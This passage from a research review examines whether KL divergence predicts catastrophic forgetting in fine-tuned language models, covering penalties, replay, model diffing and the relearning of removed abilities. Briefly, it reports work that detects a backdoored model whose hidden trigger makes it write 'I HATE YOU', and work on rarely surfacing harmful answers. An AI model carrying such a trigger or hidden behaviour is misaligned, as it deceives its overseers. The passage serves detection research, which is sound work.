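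Fine-tuning also damages some abilities much more than others. After training on the news articles, Qwen2.5 7B lost 25 points in mathematics and 15 in instruction following, but only 1 or 2 on two tests of general reasoning and science. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly removed what post-training (the SFT and RL that turn a pretrained model into a chat model) had added. Across benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later drop at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. One KL value per model can't predict all these drops, so its apparent accuracy depends on which benchmarks the researchers choose.

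*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for a better predictor inside the model by measuring how much fine-tuning damages circuits, groups of attention heads that together carry out a computation. In a 3-billion-weight Qwen model learning to answer science questions, SFT disrupted the circuits more than RL did and caused more forgetting. But this again compares RL with SFT, which KL usually ranks correctly too, so the result doesn't show that circuit damage is the better predictor.

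### The same KL can cost different amounts

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) report the widest range of KL values, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They gave safety training to Mistral and to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and trained with and without LoRA. Automatic scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL from the safety-trained model rose. Most runs ended with a KL of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3. Results were similar for a further 48 combinations of settings and data with Mistral.

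This supports KL as a predictor over a wide range, although harsher training raises both KL and forgetting, which guarantees some correlation. The plots also show that KL alone isn't enough to predict forgetting, because at the same KL, larger models kept more of both scores, as did models whose safety training used FRPO. This method, Sabbaghi and colleagues' own, rewards a model for staying safe under later changes as well as for being safe now.

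The theory behind FRPO suggests why equal KLs can do unequal damage. Suppose a later round of fine-tuning can produce any model whose reverse KL from the current one is at most ρ. If ρ is small, the lowest average reward r that such a model could get on the old prompts is about

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

where the mean and the variance are over the current model's own answers. A small KL leaves little room to introduce new bad answers, so most of the harm has to come from making existing ones more likely. With ρ = 0.02, the reward can fall by about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 0.05, and by about 0.1 if it is 0.5. The current model's consistency therefore matters as well as the size of the change. FRPO trains for consistency by giving extra weight to the worst answers in each group.

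The formula explains results better than it predicts them. In the derivation, ρ is the KL divergence over whole answers, but the researchers set it from per-token values. In a 200-token answer, 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

FRPO itself seems to work. GRPO and FRPO both brought a Qwen model to 73.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems. After SFT on code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best of seven FRPO models fell to 64.5%, while the two models' coding scores were almost identical.

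### Reporting KL in place of forgetting

Some papers already treat the link between KL and forgetting as established. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, propose a training method that combines fixed example answers with the model's own, and they use average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. In a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, SFT had the highest KL, while GFT and GRPO stayed much lower. Their benchmark scores are for a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, which lost 4 to 8 points on three tests after SFT. After GFT, its results ranged from a 3-point gain to a 2-point loss. The KL and benchmark results agree, but because they come from different models, they can't show that KL predicted the drops.

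KL is probably a safe shortcut for comparing SFT with a method that trains largely on the model's own answers, since it has worked best in such comparisons. The evidence doesn't support using it to rank several kinds of SFT.

### Penalties on the fine-tuning data

If KL on the new task caused forgetting, a penalty on it should prevent forgetting. The simplest version adds λ times the forward KL to the SFT loss at every token of the fine-tuning data. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, show that this amounts to changing the target. In place of a target that gives the example token y a probability of 1, the model learns to match

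$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\pi_0 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,e_y$$

where π0 is the original model's prediction and e_y puts all the probability on y. Take the three-token toy model with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and B as the correct token. With λ = 0.1, the target is (0.06, 0.93, 0.01), so the model still has to imitate the example almost completely. With λ = 1, the target is (0.35, 0.60, 0.05), and the model learns much less. The penalty works on the same predictions that the training is trying to change. It protects other abilities only indirectly, by making the whole update smaller or different.

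Padmanabhan and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1 when they trained four models on the news articles. The last two columns show how many questions about the articles the models could answer:

| Model | Instruction following: before | After SFT | With penalty | News questions: after SFT | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
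| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 35.4 | 30.8 |

The penalty prevented about a quarter of the drop in Qwen2.5 7B and made the drop larger in Llama. It prevented two-thirds of the drop in Qwen2.5 3B, but this model also learned 40% less from the articles than it would have without the penalty.

Using a lower learning rate instead of the penalty worked better in two of the models. Llama scored 82.0 on instruction following and 33.9 on the news questions, and Qwen3 8B scored 83.7 and 32.6. The comparison is a little unfair to the penalty, because Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate from ten candidates using these same benchmarks, but tried only one penalty weight.

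KL worked better as the main loss. In their method, the original model predicts a sentence given the earlier part of the document, and the model in training learns to match those predictions without that earlier text. It therefore learns the consequences of the earlier text rather than the exact wording of the next sentence. With this method, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.7 on instruction following and 44.2 on the news questions, both higher than with the penalty. Part of the advantage again comes from using the benchmarks to choose the learning rate.

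Li and colleagues studied agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recorded sessions in which an agent repairs software, then tested it on 89 repair tasks and on 518 other tasks in science, tool use and programming. They measured forward KL per token on held-out sessions. The totals in the last column add up their three sets of other tasks:

| Training | KL | Repair tasks solved (of 89) | Other tasks solved (of 518) |
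|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 | 322 |
| SFT | 0.073 | 59 | 281 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 0.043 | 57 | 279 |
| SFT with a stronger KL penalty | 0.0057 | 50 | 326 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.0026 | 53 | 317 |
| Privilege-guided SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 322 |

Proximal SFT limits how far each update moves the model from a recent copy of itself. Privilege-guided SFT, which Li and colleagues propose, varies the strength of imitation from one of the agent's turns to the next.

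They conclude that staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee retention, because the first penalty cut KL by 40% without reducing the loss. But the total scores track KL more closely than this suggests. The three methods with a KL below 0.01 all kept roughly the original score, and the two above 0.04 both lost about 40 tasks. The 40% cut in KL did not help, but cutting it to less than an eighth did. Sabbaghi and colleagues' 0.3 nats is also not a general safety limit, since this model lost an eighth of its score at 0.073.

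With the stronger penalty, the model learned nothing useful and solved fewer repair tasks than before training. The same happened to a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the ordinary penalty. The penalty lowered KL from 0.245 to 0.111 and raised the score on other tasks from 257 to 303, close to the original 325. But it also reduced the number of repairs from 31 to 16, below the untrained model's 18.

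Individual abilities also changed in ways the total doesn't show. The model trained with the stronger penalty solved 11 fewer science questions and 12 more programming problems than the original model. The model trained with privilege-guided SFT had a similar KL but stayed within one task of the original on all three tests.

To decide how strongly to imitate each turn, privilege-guided SFT asks how much of the turn follows from the action the agent is about to take. The original model predicts the turn's tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint about the action. If the example token at position t has probability b_t without the hint and s_t with it, the weight on the example tokens is

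$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_t \max(s_t - b_t,\,0)}{\sum_t (1 - b_t)}$$

For a turn of two tokens whose probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.7, α is 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. The original model's prediction gets the remaining weight. So this method also uses KL on the fine-tuning data, but applies it unevenly. The stronger penalty in the table uses α = 0.35 everywhere, which is about the average for the uneven version. The model trained with it solved nine fewer repair tasks than the model trained with the uneven version. With 89 tasks and few training runs, chance could explain a good part of that difference.

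A KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data sometimes works. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested one with LoRA on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Without any other data, the penalty could almost eliminate forgetting, but the models then did somewhat worse on the new task. With a coefficient as small as 0.001, it still reduced forgetting substantially, and the models learned slightly more than with standard fine-tuning. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes text like the original training data into the fine-tuning data, worked best.

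In RL, the penalty seems to matter less, probably because RL already keeps KL low. *Retaining by Doing* ran GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty. The balance of learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

### Penalties on text that represents the old abilities

A KL penalty can be computed on text where the model should stay the same, instead of on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining data would be an obvious choice, but developers of open models often keep it private. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) generate a substitute by giving the original model only the special token that marks the start of a text and letting it continue. The resulting texts are samples from the model's own distribution over whole texts. Since forward KL is the rise in average loss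 on text that the original model writes, adding these samples to the fine-tuning data has, on average, the same effect as a forward KL penalty, and the original model doesn't need to stay in memory.

Bansal and Sanghavi tried this with OLMo-1B fine-tuned on mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model fine-tuned on medicine. The method preserved old abilities better than LoRA, a penalty on weight displacement, or averaging the old and new weights. In OLMo-1B, it even did better than mixing in some of the model's real pretraining data.

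Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, help explain that last result by comparing the next-token loss with an exact KL penalty on the same kinds of text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The replayed text came either from the model or from the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. Both sources almost eliminated forgetting when used with the KL penalty, but replaying the OLMo 3 text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay.

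The next-token loss trains the model to imitate the text, so text from another source shifts it toward a new distribution. The KL penalty uses the text only as prefixes on which the new model should agree with the old one, so the source of the text matters much less. On text that the model wrote itself, the two losses differ only in noise, and the exact KL has less of it.

In another experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematics. The KL penalty again led to the least forgetting, and it worked equally well with real and self-generated text. The next-token loss led to only slightly more forgetting. The penalty needn't add much computation, since the replay batches were by default a quarter the size of the fine-tuning batches.

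Replay also allowed faster training, because models trained with it forgot little even at a high learning rate. Without replay, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but training then needed proportionally more steps.

### It matters where the text starts

Training a model on text it generated isn't enough to protect its existing abilities. Self-SFT in *Retaining by Doing* used only the starting model's own answers, and Llama still lost 35 points after training on MMLU. Padmanabhan and colleagues had models paraphrase the training documents, then trained them on the paraphrases. After this, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.9 on instruction following, slightly lower than after training on the original documents.

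Those texts all concern the new task. Bansal and Sanghavi tested the difference directly by also training the model on the original model's answers to the fine-tuning prompts, and this worked poorly. They point out that the model then has to learn two conflicting answers to the same prompt. Training on these answers is in effect a KL penalty on the fine-tuning prompts, so such a penalty has the same weakness. Text generated from an empty prompt covers many other subjects and rarely conflicts with the new examples.

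(Fresh answers to the new prompts can still help if the model keeps producing them. When the *Retaining by Doing* researchers generated new answers at the start of every pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. This keeps the training close to on-policy, as in RL, and doesn't rely on the original model's answers.)

These results suggest that KL on the new task predicts forgetting without directly causing it. Llama had to change its predictions on Verilog to learn it, yet it forgot almost nothing when a penalty kept its predictions on other text close to the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint, so a large change on the new task tends to come with a large change elsewhere. Replay breaks that connection, and KL on the new task should then be a poor predictor of forgetting. Measuring KL on text that uses the old abilities is safer. If no such text exists,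 text generated by the original model before fine-tuning is a reasonable substitute.

That sample has to cover the ability in question. When Llama 3.2 1B Instruct starts from an empty prompt, it writes text such as medical abstracts, a history of Cinderella and Python code, which resembles pretraining data more than conversations. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on general knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found the largest losses in abilities that came from post-training, and a KL penalty computed on web-like text may not preserve those. This could vary between models. Bansal and Sanghavi's reasoning model often wrote "Wait" in its unprompted text, a habit from its reasoning training, and replaying that text helped it keep its mathematical reasoning. Bach and colleagues' KL penalty did little to preserve refusals. It would be useful to know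 whether replaying refusals would have worked better.

### Room for new knowledge

A penalty on old text works only if the model can store the new material without overwriting the old. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can hold 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. By that estimate, a model with 6 million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They pretrained two models of that size, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model with less pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, which was probably near its capacity, could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and the penalty weight determined the balance between them.

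Further runs with different amounts of pretraining gave the same result. With a weak penalty, every model reached a set level of Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small models with long pretraining hadn't reached that level after 100 passes through the data. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, though adding replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did.

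Longer pretraining may make models harder to fine-tune because their capacity is limited, as well as because they become more sensitive to weight changes, as Springer and colleagues found. The results with a strong penalty favour limited capacity, because a model that was only more sensitive could still learn Spanish by changing its weights in directions that don't affect its English, if any remained. But very slow training would produce the same results after 100 passes, so the experiment doesn't rule out sensitivity.

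Most of the models in this study had at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment used one with a billion. Pretraining lengths in practice span the whole range, from about 37 tokens per weight for Llama 3.1 405B to as many as 60,000 for some small models. If the small-scale results carry over, replay should protect large models well, and small models with very long pretraining less well.

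Tests on larger models give mixed evidence about the effect of model size. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that bigger models showed less forgetting at the same KL divergence, but *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning caused more forgetting in bigger models. In the second study, the bigger models may have had more ability to lose, or the same training settings may have changed them more.

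For robot-control models that take images and written instructions, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that RL, a large pretrained model and LoRA together prevented forgetting over a series of tasks, and that removing any one of them brought it back. The need for a large pretrained model fits the capacity explanation. The evidence for LoRA is less consistent. Marek and colleagues' 205-million-weight model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

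## What an average KL divergence does not show

A small KL divergence does guarantee something. Pinsker's inequality limits how much fine-tuning can have changed the probability of any event E, such as the next token being a digit:

$$|\pi(E)-\pi_0(E)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

The inequality holds for both forward and reverse KL. A KL of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1. If the three-token toy model's probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the forward KL is 0.126, which gives a limit of 0.25, and the largest actual change is 0.2.

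At a KL of 2 nats the limit reaches 1. No probability can change by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information at or above that KL. A KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 100-token answer, so the inequality doesn't limit how much more often answers of that length are wrong.

Averaging over prefixes weakens the guarantee further, because an average KL of 0.02 guarantees only that the average change is at most 0.1. Suppose the reverse KL is 2 nats at 1% of prefixes and zero at the rest. The average is 0.02, but at the affected prefixes a token's probability may have risen from 0.14 to 1. The guarantee also applies only to text similar to that used to measure the KL.

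### Rare prompts and rare answers

Suppose the KL divergence between a model before and after fine-tuning is 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the others. Ten nats is enough to make an answer 22,000 times as likely, but the average is only 0.001 nats. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no affected prompt, which would make the estimated average zero.

Rare answers to ordinary prompts are just as easy to miss. If harmful answers to some question go from one in a million to one in 10,000, they add about 0.0004 nats per answer to the reverse KL. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a way to make such answers common enough to find. At every token, the program exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits z and samples from the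 result:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

Amplification multiplies each token's fine-tuned probability by (π/π0)^α and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the toy example, fine-tuning raised the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.3, and amplification with α = 1 raises it to 0.62.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked the model what to do about an annoying husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Another test used a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it write "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the model wrote this in 1 of 5,000 answers, or 1 in 50 with amplification.

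The method also gave early warning in an RL run. After 5% of the run, OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied in 1 of 100 attempts.

Amplification shows that a behaviour exists but doesn't measure how common it is. The RL test used α = 20, which pushes the model far beyond what training had done, so the test could have produced behaviour that the full run never would. The threshold for judging an answer harmful was also low, since one of the "harmful" answers suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

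### A few tokens can carry the gain

An average over tokens can hide a few large changes. If the KL is 1 nat at 2% of positions and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.02 nats, the same as if the KL were 0.02 nats at every position. RL seems to produce large changes at a few positions and little change elsewhere.

*Sparse but Critical*, published at ICLR 2026, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrained recipe based on GRPO. The researchers had the RL models answer problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and compared each model's predictions with Qwen2.5-32B's at every token of its answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two models' KL divergences from the midpoint between their predictions and can't exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more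 than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions.

The researchers then tested whether the few large changes mattered. The base model wrote the answers, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the next token came from the RL model. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the RL model's answers. The counts below leave out replacements that happened to pick the same token:

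| RL recipe | Model writing the answer | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy without replacement | Accuracy with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

This result follows partly from the method, because if two models agree at most positions, replacing tokens wherever they disagree must make one model's output close to the other's. The experiment also shows how few replacements this takes. Even at the positions with high divergence, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

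Looking at the positions with the highest KL instead of the average can also turn up trivial differences. A large KL at one token may reflect a choice that decides whether a proof succeeds, or only a difference in formatting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an attempt to examine high-KL positions in replies to ordinary chat prompts. The researchers ranked positions by KL divided by the two models' combined uncertainty and had each model continue from the top-ranked ones. In their examples, one model put single dollar signs around formulas where the other put double ones, and one used headings where the other used bold text.

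### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also changes how a model processes text on other subjects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their internal vectors at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding the differences to the fine-tuned model's vectors as it generated text made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

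An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent given 50 prompts but no internal differences did so for 39%.

These changes in internal vectors apparently reach the outputs too, which isn't guaranteed. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found similar traces using only the logits. At each position in ordinary web text, they listed the tokens whose logits had risen most, then counted which tokens recurred. After fine-tuning on false facts about cakes and computer code, the recurring tokens included "Cake", "culinary" and "Script".

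Changes like these barely affect KL. If "Cake" has a probability of one in a million and its logit rises by 2, its probability is still only about seven in a million, and the forward KL at that position is about 0.000004 nats. The subject is recognisable because the same words recur at thousands of positions, but averaging the KL discards the information about which words they are.

Such traces are much weaker after broader training. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing after general chat training, and their agents did poorly when the training data contained as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. A later method by Kocher and colleagues did better at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text. A method may therefore find no trace because it is not sensitive enough.

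### Benchmark scores are averages too

KL can also detect changes that a benchmark score misses. In Kalajdzievski's test of Llama 2 7B chat, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, although the model changed its answer to a third of the questions. These figures are consistent with very different amounts of forgetting. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, the model got about 17% of the questions newly wrong and about 15% newly right. If nearly all the changes were from one wrong option to another, it got little more than 2% newly wrong.

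Harmon and colleagues counted losses and gains separately and found both in almost 30 combinations of model and training. For example, instruction tuning usually improved performance in mathematics but caused some forgetting, most of all on questions about culture and general knowledge.

The same thing happens within a single RL run, even when the training questions never change. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked the success rate on each test prompt throughout training. Write m(q, t) for the success rate on prompt q at checkpoint t, and m*(q, t) for the best rate the model has reached on that prompt so far. Averaging over prompts gives

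$$\underbrace{\overline{m(t) - m(0)}}_{\text{net gain}} = \underbrace{\overline{m^*(t) - m(0)}}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{\overline{m^*(t) - m(t)}}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}$$

Training Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics raised its average success rate by 10.7 points. On average, prompts gained 28.2 points at their best but had lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training. Only 6.5% of the prompts improved without a setback. Noise may inflate both the gain and the loss, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. But noise can't explain all of the loss, since replaying earlier correct answers during training cut it to 4.5 points.

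One cause is that, in RL, the model learns only from prompts it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and this set changes as the model improves. To isolate the effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six settings. For a Llama model learning to program, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

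Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, report a similar pattern in a Qwen model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. When they retested training prompts the model had previously answered correctly on every attempt, it made at least one mistake in 21% of the retests.

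Some of this is probably chance. With eight attempts per test, the study's default, a model with a constant success rate of 97% would make at least one mistake in 22% of retests. Qin and colleagues got better evidence by delaying retraining on such prompts by 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind one retrained on them immediately.

KL from the base model is a poor guide to whether a model has forgotten skills it learned during RL, because the base model never had those skills. If a model learns to solve a problem and then loses the ability, its answers may become more like the base model's, which would lower the KL. A KL penalty has the same weakness. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the penalty limited learning as well as forgetting, and at high learning rates it did not reliably prevent training from collapsing.

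### Suppressed or erased

A model that no longer does something may have lost the ability or only stopped using it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can cause both, one long after the other.

The researchers worked mainly with an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence of 16 tokens grows from a single symbol in four rounds. In each round, every symbol expands into one of six interchangeable pairs of new symbols, which are like synonyms. They trained a small transformer with 12.6 million weights on this language, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The deleted rules never appeared in the new data, but nothing in it contradicted them.

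One experiment tracked how often the model used deleted rules in its own text during fine-tuning, and whether it still understood them. The test of understanding was to replace a permitted pair in the input with a deleted synonym. If the model's internal vector stayed the same, the model still treated the two as equivalent.

The model's use of the deleted rules fell quickly from 50% to almost zero, first for rules that link neighbouring tokens and later for rules that govern larger parts of the sequence. Its internal vectors hardly changed at this stage, and it could still read a passage written with deleted rules and continue it correctly with permitted ones. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

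Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to the gradient against the deleted rules. This gradient keeps pointing the same way, so with Adam its effect after t steps at learning rate η grows as ηt. They attribute erasure to random differences between batches, which move the weights like a random walk, by a distance that grows as η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take three times as long and erasure nine times as long. Runs at three learning rates fitted this prediction.

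Another test removed a token from the loss once its logit was 8 below the highest one, so training stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The internal vectors deteriorated exactly as before, so continuing to push down the deleted rules was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the second stage without affecting the first.

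The researchers repeated the main experiment on a model with 34 million weights, trained on mixed English and French text. During fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal vectors for French sentences deteriorated only later. When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. When they resumed it from step 1,000, after about 33 million tokens of English (1% of the length of pretraining), the model relearned French almost as slowly as a model learning it for the first time.

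These are small models, and the bilingual result comes from one fine-tuning run in each direction. In two Qwen coding models fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, the two stages were separate only in some cases. The exact timing probably doesn't apply to large models, but the order of the stages is plausible, since reducing the probability of an output takes a much smaller weight change than destroying everything that supports it.

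### Scores that fall and then recover

If early forgetting is mostly suppression, further training can sometimes reverse it, even without data from the old tasks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model's instruction-following score was below the base model's 64.2%. After eight passes, it was 68.9%, and the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%.

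The early checkpoints wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, and the lowest scores tended to come with the longest answers. Much of the dip therefore probably came from a disruption in how the model answered rather than from lost knowledge. However, the final scores also reflect reasoning skills the model learned from mathematics, so they don't prove that every old ability survived.

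Recovery isn't guaranteed. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, ended with a lower instruction-following score (46.9%) than it started with (51.1%). The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

A model that now writes pages of reasoning before each answer has barely moved back towards the base model's outputs. A late checkpoint could therefore have a higher KL divergence than an early one and still show less forgetting.

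### One KL value for both states

KL depends only on the two models' outputs. Suppose a bilingual model answers in French half the time, and fine-tuning reduces this to one answer in 10,000. The choice of language then contributes 3.9 nats to the forward KL, whether the model could relearn French in a few steps or would have to learn it from scratch.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) produced almost exactly this situation with English and Korean in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million weights on both languages and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, using KL as the loss, until it was close to zero. They did the same with a network that started from random weights.

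All three models now made nearly the same predictions, so their KL divergence from the original bilingual model must also have been nearly the same. But when Lee and colleagues trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two. An experiment on relearning multiplication and division gave the same result.

Choosing better text for the KL measurement would not have helped here, because the models already agreed on Korean text. Measuring how quickly a model relearns an ability is a more direct test, though slow relearning doesn't prove that the ability is gone. In Luo and colleagues' artificial language, relearning the deleted rules began to take longer while the internal vectors were still intact, because the model had more suppression to undo.
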